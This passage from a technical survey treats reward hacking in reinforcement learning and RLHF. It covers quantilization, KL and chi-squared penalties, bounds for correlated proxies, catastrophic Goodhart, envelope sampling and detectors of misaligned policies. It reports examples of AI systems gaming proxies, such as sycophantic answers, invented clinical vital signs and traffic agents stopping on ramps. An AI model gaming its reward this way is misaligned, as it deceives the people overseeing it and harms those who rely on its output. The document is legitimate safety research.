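That last condition can fail, because an action can also do good that the proxy leaves out. Suppose 99% of the baseline's actions each have a hidden benefit of 1, and the other 1% each do hidden harm of 99. The baseline's average net harm is then zero. But if the harmful actions have the highest proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes only those, and its expected harm is 99.

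Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines how much of the guarantee remains in such cases. If hidden benefits have a known maximum, a weaker bound still holds, and quantilizing is still the best choice. If hidden harm has a known maximum but benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the baseline or maximising the proxy outright, not from anything in between. If neither has a known maximum, only imitation has any guarantee.

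The guarantee also assumes that the baseline's own hidden cost is small. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption for the case where the same person writes the reward and demonstrates the task. That person may forget to account for some possible failures in the reward, but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. This seems reasonable for mistakes they notice, but less so for habits they don't know are harmful.

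Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to stay upright and travel forward, but the proxy measured only how far it leaned forward. An agent trained directly on the proxy leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate the best-scoring of 3,835 runs in which people controlled the robot. In the other tasks, a car had to reach a finish line on a hill, and a pinball player had to score without trapping the ball between two bumpers.

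The quantilizers achieved a better true result than direct optimisation in all three tasks. With q = 0.01, they did substantially better than plain imitation of the human runs in the robot task, but somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, because the hidden effect there could only be harmful. Carey notes that the networks learned from a limited sample of runs and only approximated a true quantilizer, so their results could fall below the bound. Most real systems would also be approximations and could fall below it for the same reason.

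### What the KL penalty does

RLHF has no cut-off. Its KL penalty lets the policy make an action much more likely if the proxy score is high enough to pay for it. Write s(a) for the proxy score of an answer. With reference model π₀ and penalty weight β, training tries to maximise

F(π) = Σ π(a) s(a) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The best policy has a simple form. Start with the reference model, multiply the probability of each answer by exp(s(a)/β), and divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

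π\*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(s(a)/β) / Z.

To see why nothing beats this, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives s(a) = β ln(π\*(a)/π₀(a)) + β ln Z. Putting this into F, the terms containing π₀ cancel and leave

F(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so F is highest at π\*.

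β determines how much a higher proxy score raises one answer's odds against another. In *GARDO*, a method for training image generators, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) write the ratio of two answers' probabilities under π\* as their ratio under the reference model times exp((s₁ − s₂)/β), where s₁ and s₂ are the answers' proxy scores. Scoring higher by β therefore multiplies an answer's odds by e, or about 2.7. If the reference model writes one answer a million times less often than another, the rarer answer must score 13.8β higher to become equally likely. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is possible when β is 0.05, since the required difference is 0.69, but not when β is 0.1, since the required difference is 1.38.

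With a very large β, the policy stays almost identical to the reference model. With a β close to 0, it almost always gives the highest-scoring answer that the reference model could write. In either case, it never gives an answer that has zero probability under the reference model. This offers little protection with language models, because they assign some probability to almost any text.

If the proxy score has a limited range, the KL penalty gives a guarantee much like the quantilizer's. For scores between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no answer becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. By the earlier argument, with this factor in place of 1/q, the expected hidden cost is at most exp(1/β) times the reference model's. The factor is 2.7 for β = 1, about 148 for β = 0.2, and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. A proxy without a limited range gives no such cap, which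 is a serious problem when its errors are heavy-tailed.

The penalty didn't correct the proxy's error in the flattery example. Under the formula, when the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the proxy alone determines which one the trained model favours, even if the proxy ranks them the wrong way round. When the proxy ranks them correctly, the penalty only slows improvement. He and colleagues conclude that only answers with misleading scores need a penalty.

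Nobody can identify those answers with certainty, so the method compares the proxy's ranking of each image within a batch with the rankings from two other reward models. It then applies the penalty to the roughly 10% of images that the proxy overrates most by this comparison. One of the proxies tested measured whether the words in an image were readable. Ordinary training on that proxy produced noisy, unrealistic images with blurry backgrounds, while the method kept more of the original quality.

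He and colleagues also occasionally replace the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, so that the penalty doesn't hold back further progress. The new reference is no longer the model that somebody originally checked, and staying close to it doesn't guarantee staying close to the original. Suppose each round applies the penalty to every answer and trains to the optimum. The first round multiplies the original probabilities by exp(s(a)/β), the second does so again, and k rounds give the same result as training once with β divided by k. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. He and colleagues report that their method still prevented reward hacking, as judged by measures they had not trained on.

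### When is a score a proxy at all?

The bounds so far hold however bad the proxy is. The quantilizer bound, for example, holds even if the quantilizer ranks actions at random. To show that optimising a proxy also improves the true objective, we have to assume some relation between the two, and assumptions that real proxies satisfy are surprisingly hard to find.

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues called a proxy unhackable if raising its return can never lower the true return. Laidlaw and colleagues object that a proxy meets this definition only if it is the true reward up to scaling. If we picture the proxy and the true reward as arrows, any angle between them means that some direction of movement goes forward along one and backward along the other. A proxy is hackable if even one pair of policies differs in such a direction, so nearly every proxy is hackable by this standard, including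 those that work well in practice.

Other researchers have assumed that the proxy differs from the true reward by at most a fixed amount in every situation. The highway merge is a counterexample, because a car that stops on the ramp raises the average speed of all the cars while its own commute time grows for as long as it waits.

Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation condition is weaker than both of these assumptions because it concerns only the baseline's usual behaviour. Each reward is standardised by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken under the base policy, which gives z for the true reward and z̃ for the proxy. The proxy is r-correlated if the average of z × z̃ over the base policy's occupancy measure is r, and r is greater than 0. The two rewards can still differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches, and by a great deal in situations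 it reaches very rarely.

This definition allows for a proxy that is sensible at first and fails later. Laidlaw and colleagues checked whether familiar cases fit the definition, using three of Pan and colleagues' environments, a language model, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the diabetes simulator, they swapped the rewards so that the true objective was the patient's health and the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. The swap avoids the earlier doubt about whether the supposedly worse policy was worse.

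In all five cases, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy without a penalty reduced the true reward below the base policy's. In the traffic simulator, the true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,400. For the language model, where a larger reward model stood in for the true objective, it fell from 16.4 to 9.2. The definition therefore covers the cases people usually call reward hacking. However, the five environments were chosen because they were known to be hackable, so they can't show how often the definition would misclassify others.

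### A guaranteed improvement

Correlation under the baseline is enough to prove something about the true reward, provided the policy doesn't move too far. The proof measures distance by the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. With μ₀ as the baseline's occupancy measure and μ as the new policy's,

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀.

Because χ² divides by μ₀, it becomes large when a policy often does what the baseline rarely does. In the flattery example, where the two probabilities go from 50–50 to 90–10, χ² is 0.64 and the KL divergence is 0.368 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from its baseline, but its χ² is 99.

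Let g be the policy's gain over the baseline in proxy return, and t its gain in true return, each in standard deviations of that reward under the baseline. Theorem 5.1 in Laidlaw and colleagues' paper is

t ≥ (1/r) × ( g − √((1 − r²) χ²) ).

It holds for any policy that never does anything the baseline never does. To prove it, split the standardised proxy into two parts, z̃ = r z + e. The first follows the true reward, and e is the rest. Under the baseline, e averages zero, and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Moving to the new policy changes the average of e by

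Σ (μ − μ₀) e = Σ (√μ₀ × e) × ( (μ − μ₀)/√μ₀ ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum of products is at most the square root of Σ μ₀ e², which is √(1 − r²), times the square root of Σ (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀, which is √χ². The proxy's gain g is r times the true gain t, plus the change in e, so g is at most r t + √((1 − r²) χ²). Solving for t gives the theorem.

Some of the proxy's gain may come from its error, but staying close to the baseline limits how much. Suppose r = 0.8, so √(1 − r²) = 0.6, and the policy has gained 1.5 standard deviations on the proxy. If χ² is 4, the error can account for at most 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 of the gain, so the true reward has risen by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the error could account for 1.8, which is more than the whole gain. The theorem then does not guarantee any improvement, and allows a loss of up to 0.375 standard deviations.

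For a given χ², a weaker correlation lowers the largest true gain that can be guaranteed, despite the factor of 1/r. The proxy gain g can never exceed √χ², and Laidlaw and colleagues use this to show that the guaranteed true gain is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ². That is half of √χ² for r = 0.8 and about a quarter of it for r = 0.5.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improve the bound by finding the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. They get

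t ≥ r g − √( (1 − r²) (χ² − g²) ).

The first term is the true gain we would expect from the correlation alone. The second allows for changes in behaviour that the proxy doesn't register but the true reward might. These are the two guarantees for r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.5:

| χ² | Theorem 5.1 | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.41 |
| 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.375 | −0.36 |

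A policy can't reach this proxy gain with a χ² below 2.25. At that minimum, the worst-case bound is much better than the one in Theorem 5.1, but both reach zero at the same distance, where χ² = g²/(1 − r²). The improved bound therefore doesn't let developers move any further from the baseline before they lose the guarantee of improvement.

Theorem 5.1 also applies to a quantilizer, whose χ² is 1/q − 1. If proxy scores are normally distributed and r = 0.8, keeping the top fifth of the baseline's behaviour gains 1.4 standard deviations on the proxy at a χ² of 4, which guarantees a true gain of 0.25 standard deviations. Keeping the top tenth gains 1.75 at a χ² of 9, but that χ² is slightly too large for the theorem to guarantee any true gain. The limit on hidden cost still holds at q = 0.1, but it only bounds how much worse the outcome can get.

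In some environments, no policy has a positive guarantee. The baseline may already have the best possible proxy score, or every improvement may require an action the baseline never takes. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct examples, for any r between 0 and 1, in which a policy could improve both rewards using only actions the baseline takes, yet the bound never rises above zero. Even then, a policy that maximises the bound can't be worse than the baseline, because the baseline itself has a bound of zero.

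RLHF usually penalises distance between action distributions, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no such penalty can give this kind of guarantee in every environment. For a chatbot that writes a single answer to each prompt, however, this distance equals the distance between occupancy measures, so the theorem applies if developers measure it with χ².

### Estimating the correlation

Using the theorem requires a value for r, but r is defined using the true reward, which nobody can fully measure. The guarantee is sensitive to r. In the example with χ² = 4, the guarantee falls from 0.70 standard deviations when r is 0.9 to 0.10 when r is 0.7, and there is no guarantee when r is below about 0.66.

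Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for reward models that learn from data, r is at least 1 − ε if the model's average squared error on the baseline's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance. For example, an average squared error of one fifth of the variance guarantees an r of at least 0.8. But measuring that error also requires true rewards, or careful human judgements that stand in for them.

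Liu and colleagues treat r as a setting that the developer chooses. The lower the value, the less training relies on the proxy. They train the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the chosen r. In five environments, the resulting policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and did better on average across a wide range of correlations. This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but the guarantee still fails if the actual correlation is lower than the chosen one.

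Developers could also estimate r by having people carefully score a sample of the baseline's behaviour. Suppose they score 100 independent cases and find a correlation of 0.8. If both rewards are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.72 to 0.86, so the guaranteed gain in the example could be between about 0.15 and 0.56. Scoring more cases would narrow that range.

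Sampling more cases helps much less with rare disasters. Suppose the true reward has a variance of 1 in ordinary situations, but once in a million situations the baseline does something that lowers the true reward by 1,000. This doubles the variance of the true reward, because variance depends on squared differences. If the proxy gives the disaster an average score, the actual correlation is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, and the guarantee in the example disappears. A sample of 10,000 cases has a 99% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the estimate of r would still be close to 0.8.

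## When does a small distance from the baseline hide a large failure?

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while something very rare becomes common. Suppose the baseline gives a disastrous answer once in a million times. In nats, the cheapest way for a new model to do so more often is to multiply the probability of every disastrous answer by the same factor and scale down all the others equally. If p is the baseline's rate of disasters and q is the new model's, the divergence is then

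q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Any other model with the same rate q has at least this divergence, so the formula gives the highest rate that a given budget allows. In the last column of the table, the same budget applies to the chi-squared divergence.

| Budget | Highest disaster rate under KL | Highest disaster rate under χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.03% |
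| 1 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 76% | 0.3% |

In OpenAI's early experiments, reinforcement learning could move about ten nats from the baseline before the true objective began to fall. Even 0.1 nats allows disasters to become 12,000 times as common, and someone who reads 100 answers from that model still has a 30% chance of seeing no disasters. KL divergence and χ² were of similar size in the flattery example, but they differ greatly here because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of a probability ratio, while χ² depends on the ratio itself.

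The average over prompts can hide a failure in the same way. A model that matches the baseline on 999 prompts in 1,000 and diverges from it by 10 nats on the other has an average divergence of 0.01 nats. If that prompt contains a particular phrase, the model could respond disastrously to the phrase 76% of the time.

This is only what a KL budget permits. Training will move towards rare answers only if the proxy rewards them.

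### Catastrophic Goodhart

The proxy can reward rare answers so highly that the reward outweighs almost any penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy score as the true value V plus an error X, and study the case where the score has a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

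For example, suppose the baseline's proxy scores follow a Pareto distribution in which the chance of exceeding t is t⁻² for any t above 1. The average score is 2. Suppose a new model gives a total probability of 1/t to the answers scoring above t, but keeps the baseline's proportions among those answers and among the rest.

| t | Baseline's chance of exceeding t | New model's chance | New average score | KL divergence in nats |
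|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 3.64 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 3.96 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 4.00 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 4.00 | 0.00001 |

The average score doubles from 2 to about 4, while the distance from the baseline falls towards zero as t grows. Answers that score above t average 2t, so giving them a total probability of 1/t always adds about 2 to the average. The distance is roughly 1/t times the logarithm of how many times more common those answers have become, and that logarithm grows much more slowly than t. Giving answers that score above a million a total probability of 50 in a million raises the average to 102, at a distance of less than 0.001 nats.

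If these enormous scores come from error, hardly anything else about the model has changed. At t = 1,000, the new model draws 999 answers in 1,000 from the baseline's ordinary range, so its average quality stays about the same while its proxy score doubles. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score with a finite average, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the baseline. If the true value has a light tail, its average stays close to the baseline's under such a policy, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

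The result is milder than its name, since the model ends up about as good as it was before training. But that depends on the condition on the true value. The same theorem applies to harm in place of the proxy score. If the harm done by the baseline's answers has a heavy tail, some model at a tiny KL divergence from the baseline does an arbitrarily large amount of harm on average.

The argument also applies to language models because a reward model scores the finished text. We can raise the baseline's probability of whole answers that score above t and lower the probability of the rest. Some policy produces exactly this new distribution one word at a time. Its divergences from the baseline at each word add up to the divergence between the two distributions over whole answers, so if the total is small, the divergence at each word is also small.

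A heavier KL penalty doesn't solve the problem when the score s is heavy-tailed. The formula for the best policy divides by Z, the average of exp(s/β) under the reference model, and Z is infinite however large the penalty weight β is. No best policy exists, because for any policy there is another with a higher score after the penalty.

### Light tails and independent errors

When the baseline's scores have light tails, a small divergence does limit how much the average score can rise. If the scores follow a normal distribution, raising their average by m standard deviations requires a divergence of at least m²/2 nats. A divergence of 0.006 nats, which doubled the Pareto average, could raise the normal average by only about 0.11 standard deviations.

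Kwa and colleagues also give conditions under which optimisation works. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true value under the best policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero. For example, when both follow a standard normal distribution, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp((V + X)/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Since V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the average of V becomes 1/β, as it would if training had rewarded V alone. The only loss is that half of the divergence comes from raising the error.

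Independence is a strong assumption, and weakening it even slightly can break the result. In one counterexample, V again follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V, but a very high score almost always comes from a large error, which can occur only when V is at most 1. As we select harder for a high score, the average true value therefore approaches a finite limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but it should be 1, because within the range from −1 to 1, values near 1 are the most likely to produce very high scores. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, the average true value would keep rising, so removing the error from the best answers makes the outcome worse.

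The choice of divergence also matters. In the Pareto example, the χ² divergence stays close to 1 from t = 100 upwards, while the KL divergence vanishes. The proxy's gain is at most √χ² standard deviations, but this limits the gain only if the standard deviation is finite. It is finite for a Pareto tail of t⁻³, so χ² limits the gain there, while KL still does not. For a tail of t⁻², the standard deviation is infinite and even χ² gives no firm limit.

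*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) contains a similar result for Rényi divergences of order greater than 1, a family whose member of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²). A fixed budget on any of these divergences keeps the proxy score bounded when the tails are sub-Weibull. Such tails can be heavier than exponential, like exp(−√t), but still fall faster than any power of t. The result limits how far the proxy can rise, but it does not show that the true objective improves. Heavy tails remain an open problem for KL penalties, and the guarantees in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) depend on light-tailed noise.

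### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words) with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 2. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama 2 text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but a chat model is a much more realistic baseline than random text.

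Sampling rarely reaches the extremes of reward, so they also searched for the highest-reward token sequences, using a method other researchers had developed to get past chatbots' safety training. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, but Llama's probability of writing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With the same divergence, a policy could instead give only answers whose reward is in the top 1 in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary answers. Catastrophic Goodhart requires answers that score extremely highly but are much less improbable than this sequence, and the search didn't find any.

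This is moderately good evidence about those two models. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and a light-tailed score doesn't strictly prove that the error is light-tailed, because errors and true values could offset each other. Kwa and colleagues think this is unlikely. They are more worried about future sources of reward, since heavy tails are common in the world, for example in financial returns.

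Even with a heavy-tailed reward, training might not find the policies in the theorem, which are just one family that scores well. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow, which could leave room for real improvement. They consider the failure more likely if developers cap the divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it at a target. Under a cap, any divergence used for better answers is unavailable for rare answers with huge scores. The rare answers can raise the reward without limit, while better answers can raise it only by a limited amount, so the highest-scoring policy under the cap gives up quality.

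Clipping the reward to a fixed range prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Some proxies already have such a range, like a test that a program either passes or fails. But clipping can introduce a new error if the true objective has extreme values. A stock-trading agent with a clipped reward would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true score can't explain why that score eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depend on the true score, so that answers the reward model overrates also tend to be worse. Light tails alone are therefore not enough to rule out a fall in the true score.

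### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

A penalty on action distributions can miss a failure too, because slight changes at each step can add up to a very different occupancy measure. Laidlaw and colleagues found this in the diabetes simulator, with Pan and colleagues' rewards swapped so that the proxy favours saving money on insulin. The baseline imitates a standard dosing controller. One trained policy stayed close to it at each step and was only somewhat more likely to give slightly less insulin. But the shortfall built up until the patient's glucose was typically far outside the healthy range, and the policy's occupancy measure barely resembled the baseline's.

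Laidlaw and colleagues also use an environment with four situations to prove that this weakness is general. In two of them, the policy has no influence and the proxy agrees with the true reward, which makes the overall correlation positive. The other two are a good situation and a bad one, where the proxy has the wrong sign. One action keeps the policy in the good situation, and another moves it permanently to the bad one.

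Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the reward discount is 0.1% per step. The baseline takes the harmful action 0.1% of the time, and a new policy takes it 0.2% of the time. Their action distributions in the good situation differ by only 0.0004 nats, but the discounted share of the run spent in the bad situation rises from 12.5% to 16.7%, and the true return falls by 0.08 standard deviations.

If the run is ten times longer and both rates are ten times smaller, the divergence between the action distributions shrinks to a tenth, while the loss stays the same. So for any penalty on action distributions that a designer fixes in advance, some environment has runs long enough to make the penalty negligible. The proof covers f-divergences, including KL and χ², with any increasing scale for the penalty. It doesn't show that such penalties fail in every environment, or that a designer who knows the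 environment can't find one that works.

The χ² divergence between the occupancy measures is about 0.028 for both run lengths. At that value, Theorem 5.1 correctly gives no guarantee of improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for a chatbot that writes one answer to each prompt, the KL divergence is the same for actions and for occupancy measures. This is true even if we treat each token as a separate action, as long as we add up the tokens' divergences instead of averaging them. Each piece of text can arise in only one way, so the text so far shows every choice the model has made. This no longer holds when the model uses tools or talks with a person, because the tool's or person's responses are partly random and different actions can lead to the same result.

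### Comparing the penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in the same five environments where they had checked their definition of reward hacking. Penalising occupancy measures is harder than penalising actions, because nobody can calculate a neural network's occupancy measure directly. They therefore trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell the new policy's situations and actions from the baseline's. Its output estimates the logarithm of how much more often the new policy reaches each situation and action than the baseline does. Training subtracts a penalty based on that estimate from the proxy reward, updates the policy, and repeats.

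The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
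| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| χ² on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse caused by training on the proxy alone. In the glucose task, penalising actions did no better than keeping the baseline, but penalising occupancy recovered most of the improvement available from training on the true reward. Nearly all of that difference came from switching to occupancy, since KL and χ² gave similar results when applied to occupancy. The choice of χ² mattered more in the tomato grid. In the pandemic task, even the best penalty left the policy far behind one trained on the true reward.

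For the language model, χ² did slightly better than KL in the median run and had a larger advantage in reliability. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the baseline's, and it preferred the χ² models' answers 52% to 54% of the time, depending on the run. For KL the range was 12% to 54%, because one of the five runs had hacked its reward.

These figures make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried many penalty weights and reported the one with the best true reward. Developers can't choose that way, since they can't see the true reward. The choice matters in the glucose task, where few settings beat the baseline. None of the 21 settings that penalised actions did. Among those that penalised state-action occupancy, 3 of 14 beat it with KL and 3 of 7 with χ².

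Theorem 5.1 suggests a penalty weight of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the baseline. For glucose, that weight is 0.03 if r is 0.8, and a run with a similar weight of 0.025 had a good score of −50.9. Someone who trusted the proxy less and assumed an r near zero would choose 0.05. The run with that weight scored −113.3, considerably worse than the baseline, even though a heavier penalty should have kept the policy closer to the baseline. The theorem concerns exact divergences, and the discriminator only estimates them. χ² depends on the exponential of the discriminator's output, so small errors in that output become large errors in χ². Training crashed when the researchers removed their limit on the penalty.

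### Repairing the proxy first

A better measure of distance does not correct the proxy's mistakes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a "last-resort hedge" for this reason and argues for correcting the reward. Developers usually correct it by asking experts to label some of the baseline's answers, but an answer the baseline gives once in a million times is unlikely to be among them.

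Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose a different way to choose which answers experts label. Their method, envelope sampling, starts from a cheap judge, such as a language model that grades answers, and a range of plausible corrections to it. For each possible answer, it finds the highest probability that training could give that answer under any of those corrections. It then scales these probabilities to add up to 1 and samples answers from the resulting distribution for experts to label. Developers use the labels to correct the judge, then train against it with the usual KL penalty.

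The reason for this choice is a bound on how much worse the trained model is than one trained on the experts' own judgements, after subtracting the KL penalty in both cases. With penalty weight β, the shortfall is at most

C × (variance of the corrected judge's remaining error) / (2β),

where the variance is over the answers chosen for labelling. C is the largest factor by which any plausible trained model could make an answer more common than it is among those answers. If experts label the baseline's output and training could raise a one-in-a-million answer to 76%, C is at least 760,000. The envelope makes the worst-case C as small as possible. With only two possible answers, it is at most 2.

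Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on trivia questions for which the user had suggested a wrong answer. The model could give either the correct answer or the user's, and initially chose the user's 3.1% of the time. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, so optimising against it raised the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's own answers left the error rate above 33%, because nearly all of those answers were already correct. Using 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope instead reduced the error rate to 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the model.

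A second experiment used a more realistic task, writing clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. The researchers gave another model just eight labelled notes and had it rewrite the judge's instructions. When those notes came from the original model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0%. The judge's completeness score rose in both cases, so it didn't reveal the difference.

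Overall quality was 0.651 before training and 0.658 after training with the envelope, so the method mainly prevented damage in this experiment. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assessed the notes instead of the physicians who would normally do so.

Envelope sampling is a promising remedy for rare answers that a judge overrates, because optimisation makes these answers common. It helps less with the other failures. Its theory requires the judge's error to be bounded, which excludes the heavy tails behind catastrophic Goodhart. It also treats each output as a whole, so it doesn't address harm that builds up through an environment. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically can't verify its main assumption, that the judge is already close to the truth.

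## Can distance from a trusted policy reveal a misaligned one?

Penalties and corrected judges help only the people who control a model's training. Someone who receives a finished model can still measure its distance from a trusted baseline, but then has to decide whether that distance is suspicious. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem in 2022. They had found that larger policies could turn harmful with little warning, as when self-driving cars learned to stop on a highway ramp, and they wanted to detect such changes without knowing the true reward.

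### The Polynomaly benchmark

Their benchmark, Polynomaly, has five tasks. Each supplies a trusted policy and a set of unknown ones, and a detector must give each unknown policy a suspicion score. Three tasks use the highway merge, each with a different flaw in the proxy. Another uses a bottleneck where a road narrows from four lanes to two and then to one, and the last uses the COVID simulator. The policies within a task learned from the same proxy but have networks of different sizes.

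Pan and colleagues averaged each policy's true reward over 5 runs in the traffic simulator and 32 in the COVID simulator. One of the researchers then compared these averages and labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous. The benchmark leaves out the ambiguous policies, and 38 of the remaining 74 are problematic.

The trusted policies are small or medium-sized networks, ranging from one layer of 4 units to two layers of 96, because smaller policies had earned a reasonable true reward without reward hacking. People had verified that their reward was acceptable, though not the highest possible. A suboptimal baseline is realistic, since nobody would need to replace one that couldn't be improved.

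Only one person labelled the policies, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed. Leaving out the ambiguous policies removes the borderline cases that a detector would meet in practice. A "problematic" policy is one with a low true reward compared with the rest of the collection, and it isn't always harmful. In the COVID task, for example, a policy may count as problematic only because it imposed restrictions early.

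### How the detectors measure distance

The detector runs the unknown policy in the simulator and compares it with the trusted policy at regular intervals. At each comparison, it computes two action distributions for the situation the unknown policy has reached: P for the unknown policy and Q for the trusted one. The trusted policy never controls the run. A traffic run lasts 270 steps, and the detector compares the policies at every tenth step, which gives 27 comparisons. A COVID run lasts 200 days, and the detector compares the policies every day.

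Pan and colleagues use two measures of the distance between P and Q. With M as the average of the two distributions, they are

Jensen–Shannon(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

Hellinger(P, Q) = ½ Σ ( √P(a) − √Q(a) )².

For a continuous action, such as a car's acceleration, the sum becomes an integral. Unlike KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance give the same value whichever policy comes first, and both have an upper limit. The limit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, for the Jensen–Shannon divergence and 1 for this version of the Hellinger distance, which omits the square root that textbooks usually take.

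Suppose there are two possible actions. The unknown policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the trusted policy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average M gives each action a probability of 0.5. Each of the two KL terms is therefore 0.368 nats, as in the flattery example, and so is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Hellinger distance is 0.4.

To get one score for the whole policy, the detector has to combine the distances from all the comparisons. It can take their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest). If the reversal above happens at one of 27 sampled steps and the policies agree at the other 26, the mean is only 0.014 but the range is 0.368.

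Suppose another policy chooses 70–30 wherever the trusted one chooses 50–50. The divergence is 0.021 at every step, so the mean is 0.021 and the range is zero. This mild, constant difference is more suspicious than the single complete reversal when judged by the mean, but not suspicious at all when judged by the range.

Either score can also miss a brief deviation. In the traffic tasks, a one-step deviation has only a one in ten chance of falling on a step that the detector compares.

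### Results on the benchmark

The table below gives Pan and colleagues' results for three detectors, with the AUROC followed by the highest F-1 score at any threshold. The last column, calculated from the number of problematic policies, gives the F-1 score for flagging every policy.

| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
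| Merge, aims wrongly weighted | 7 of 10 | 81.0%, 0.824 | 81.0%, 0.824 | 76.2%, 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6%, 0.818 | 74.6%, 0.818 | 57.1%, 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Merge, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7%, 0.583 | 55.4%, 0.646 | 71.4%, 0.842 | 0.467 |
| Bottleneck, aims wrongly weighted | 9 of 12 | 88.9%, 0.900 | 88.9%, 0.900 | 74.1%, 0.857 | 0.857 |
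| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2%, 0.706 | 59.5%, 0.750 | 88.1%, 0.923 | 0.632 |

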